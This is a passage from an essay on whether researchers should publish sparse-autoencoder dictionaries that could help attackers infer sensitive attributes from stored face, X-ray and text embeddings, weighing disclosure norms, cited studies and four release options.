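### The argument for withholding a tool

A researcher who withholds a tool to protect the people in stored embeddings is relying on four premises:

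1. Attackers hold embeddings that they want to interpret.
2. The tool lowers a cost that matters to them.
3. Defenders gain less from it, or gain later.
4. Withholding it would keep it from attackers.

If any of these is false, the argument fails.

Some attackers hold embeddings. They have a reason to interpret the embeddings if they don't also have the original data, as when a research group receives another hospital's X-ray embeddings.

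### Whether the tool lowers a cost that matters

Older attacks such as probes and vec2text work well without any interpretability tool. When researchers have compared sparse features with probes, the features have rarely done better. Sparse features might still help attackers who don't know what to look for or who have very few labels, though nobody has tested the few-label case on face templates.

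A finished dictionary could still save an attacker time. Suppose an attacker wants to infer 40 attributes from face templates, and finding photographs, labelling them with CLIP and training 40 probes takes two days. With a named dictionary, the job might take an hour. Two days' work won't deter a thief who spent weeks breaking into a server, but it might deter an employee who is idly curious about colleagues. Ready-made tools therefore matter most to casual attackers. A published set of 40 probes would help them just as much, so anyone who withholds dictionaries for this reason should also withhold probes.

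### Whether defenders gain less

Defenders often need to do what attackers do. A custodian must find the signs of chest tubes in X-ray embeddings before removing them. Todorov and colleagues present template editing as a way to hide sex, age or ethnicity and to study bias. Gwern's proposal in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* could also help both defenders and attackers. It includes finding the exact words that let a model identify an author, who could then change them. It also includes comparing authors' personas to look for relatives, which could help someone trying to unmask the authors.

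Finding a leak helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing software flaws tends to favour defence because a patch is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. They contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building.

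Embeddings are somewhere in between. Operators can erase an attribute, encrypt their vectors or delete them, but each operator has to do so separately, and erasure makes matching less accurate. Attackers may well be faster. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.

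Who benefits from a new interpretability tool therefore depends on when the embeddings are shared or stolen. A custodian that has not yet shared its embeddings can immediately use the tool to check them. If a company's templates were stolen last year, the company cannot use the tool to protect the people in them, but the thief can use it to learn more about those people.

According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), security researchers have long defended open work on tools such as encrypted messaging and Tor, which hides who is visiting a website. Criminals use these tools, but so do dissidents and journalists, and people learn to limit the harm by studying the tools. The comparison with interpretability tools only partly fits, because a dissident can install Tor, but someone whose face template is in a company's database can't use a dictionary to protect it. Outside researchers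 can still use a dictionary to show what a popular encoder reveals, which might push the company to act.

### Whether withholding would work

Withholding a face dictionary wouldn't stop a competent attacker. SCOUT's training photographs are public, and FaceMINT had already applied sparse autoencoders to face templates in 2025. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. A face dictionary should be much easier to reproduce than GPT-2.

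Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since many others have less skill and computing power. They also reject two common excuses: that somebody else would soon publish the same work, and that one more paper adds little to what is already known. Every researcher could say this, so they think each researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do. This is a good reply to someone who releases a dictionary because another team will. But it adds little to the case against releasing sparse autoencoders, because attackers could still use logistic regression if the whole field kept its dictionaries secret.

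Withholding works far better if the encoder is private. Suppose a hospital group trains its own X-ray encoder, never releases it, and sends partners only embeddings. The partners can't embed public X-rays to train a probe, and few of them have labels for any of the patients. If a researcher inside the group published a dictionary with named features, any partner could check every patient for each named attribute. Hardly any other defender would benefit, because only the hospital group uses the encoder. All four premises hold here, so the researcher should publish the findings without the dictionary.

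### Why telling the vendor first fits badly

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor privately and publish after an agreed delay, so the vendor has time to fix the flaw before attackers hear about it. Lent and colleagues describe this practice, which is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure and has an international standard.

Researchers who find that embeddings reveal sensitive attributes may have nobody suitable to tell. Anyone can download a public face encoder, and the people who trained it may not know who uses it. Even commercial vendors can be hard to reach. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, was usually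 in scope (90%), but harmful output (45%) and hallucination (17%) often weren't. A vendor might consider attribute inference in or out of scope, because it exposes personal data but the encoder is working as intended and nobody has broken into it.

There is also no real patch, and such problems can last for years. For example, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reports that over a decade of research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, has brought little progress on robustness. An operator that still has the original photographs can re-embed them with a different encoder, but that encoder will probably record sex and ethnicity too. The operator can also erase the attribute from its stored vectors. Neither step affects vectors that someone has already stolen.

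Lent and colleagues discuss a similar problem, using a hypothetical case from Kohno and colleagues in which an implanted medical device has a security flaw and its manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw respects the patients' right to know about it, but it may frighten them when they can do little about it. Researchers with no vendor to tell can also report a flaw privately to a computer emergency response team. Such a team could warn large operators to stop sharing embeddings, but it couldn't protect people whose embeddings attackers already have.

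Telling one organisation first makes sense when the finding is about that organisation's data. If researchers discover that a hospital's released embeddings reveal whether patients had chest tubes, the hospital can stop sharing the embeddings and ask recipients to delete their copies. Delaying publication by a few weeks would be a small inconvenience for the researchers and could protect many patients.

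### What researchers say about misuse

Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on the security of language technology, which they found partly by searching for work on inversion. It was not common practice in these papers to minimise harm or to tell vendors before publishing.

Researchers who build sparse autoencoders tend to discuss misuse briefly, if at all. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) names inferring sensitive attributes as a possible misuse, then states, without testing it, that its method does not amplify existing risks. The paper mainly finds that its autoencoder recovers meaningful structure that earlier types miss, including in CLIP's embeddings, so some of that structure might concern people. The claim about risk may still be true, because a probe could probably find the same attributes. Comparing the autoencoder with a probe on a public collection of labelled faces would have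 been a simple way to check.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, changed a few features in a speech generator to make its voices sound angry, happy or sad. They warn that methods like theirs "may also be repurposed beyond the intended analysis setting", though they worry mainly about deceptive and manipulative speech. The impact statement in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) lists exposing private information from training data among the possible harms. By contrast, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) answers a checklist question about safeguards with "Our model is not high risk of misuse." Todorov and colleagues do not discuss attackers in the main text of SCOUT, although they search for sensitive features such as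 being overweight or wearing a bindi.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, regards interpretability techniques as inherently dual-use. It advises researchers to think carefully before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, but doesn't see dual use as a reason to restrict the research itself.

A wider debate about publishing interpretability research concerns a different danger, that it will help companies build more capable AI faster than it helps anyone make AI safe. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) recommend showing riskier work to fewer people, with audiences ranging from a few trusted colleagues to a specialist forum, the readers of a preprint or a whole conference. They urge caution because nobody can unpublish a finding, and because a small number of findings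 have most of the impact. Publishing five minor results without harm therefore doesn't show that a major one will be harmless.

Limiting the audience could also protect privacy, but their ranking of methods doesn't apply there. They consider probing fairly safe because it seldom suggests how to build a better model, yet a probe is the standard attack on stored embeddings. Conversely, an insight that made language models cheaper to run would worry them a great deal but might reveal nothing about anyone's face template.

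Hobbhahn and Chan also collected other researchers' opinions. Stephen Casper thought that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and Neel Nanda thought that the choice of research matters more than publication norms. This advice is useful for attribute extraction, because a team that only wants to demonstrate a new autoencoder can use features for hats and glasses instead of looking for one for ethnicity.

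In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one reader quotes the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who argues that secrecy would keep interpretability tools poor, because technology improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. That is a strong argument for releasing code, but the same process would also give attackers better tools.

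A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* later wrote that no capability advance credited to interpretability seemed to have lasted. The commenter didn't conclude that everything should be published, because one lasting advance could have a very large effect. Privacy risks are easier to assess, because researchers can try the attack on public data before they release the tool.

### Four ways to release a dictionary

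| Attacker | Full release | Release with a leakage audit | Dictionary on request | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled thief who can run the encoder | Saves hours or days | Saves the same time and shows which attributes to try | Trains their own | Trains their own, or waits |
| Curious employee with little skill | Makes the attack easy | Makes the attack easy, but warns the employer | Probably gives up, unless a copy leaks | Has to wait |
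| Recipient who can't run the encoder | May make the attack possible | May make it possible, unless the audit persuades the researchers to hold the dictionary back | Can't use it unless a copy leaks | Has to wait |
| Operator misusing its own data | Saves some work | Saves some work, but outsiders know what it could infer | Trains its own | Trains its own |

Researchers can learn whether they have something worth withholding from an audit that compares the features with a linear probe, though the audit alone won't stop an attacker. Suppose the features reach an AUROC of 0.80 from five examples of each kind and the probe reaches only 0.65. The dictionary would give real help to attackers with few labels, and the researchers could withhold it while publishing the paper and code. If the probe did as well as the features at every number of labels, a full release would add little to what attackers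 can already do, unless they couldn't train a probe.

The audit should also subtract what an attacker could learn by imputation, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) recommends for tests of attribute inference. It should use a strong attack, because a weak one will understate the risk, as the standard audit did in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*.

Releasing a dictionary only on request has a precedent in Grover, a model that generates fake news so that researchers can study and detect it. For several months, its developers sent the larger versions only to researchers who requested them by email. A face dictionary would be hard to control in this way because the file is small. If 50 people received it and each had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 64%. Releasing the dictionary without the feature names would achieve even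 less, since anyone with the encoder and suitable photographs could use SCOUT's method to find the feature for a chosen concept in under five minutes.

Researchers can also publish their measurements and withhold the tool. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can manipulate which sources AI search engines cite. The researchers published their results but withheld the templates for generating manipulative content. They reasoned that companies already sell such services, that defenders need the results more than manipulators do, and that nobody could judge how serious the problem is without measurements. An interpretability team could likewise report which attributes it found and how accurately its features predict them, without releasing the directions. Operators would learn what to test for but would have to train their own probes.

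Delaying publication helps only if operators use the time to delete, encrypt or alter their embeddings. A thief who already has a set of face templates can wait six months, because the ethnicity of the people in them won't change. The researchers would therefore need to tell operators at the start which attributes are at risk. Otherwise, the delay would mostly hold up people checking for leaks.
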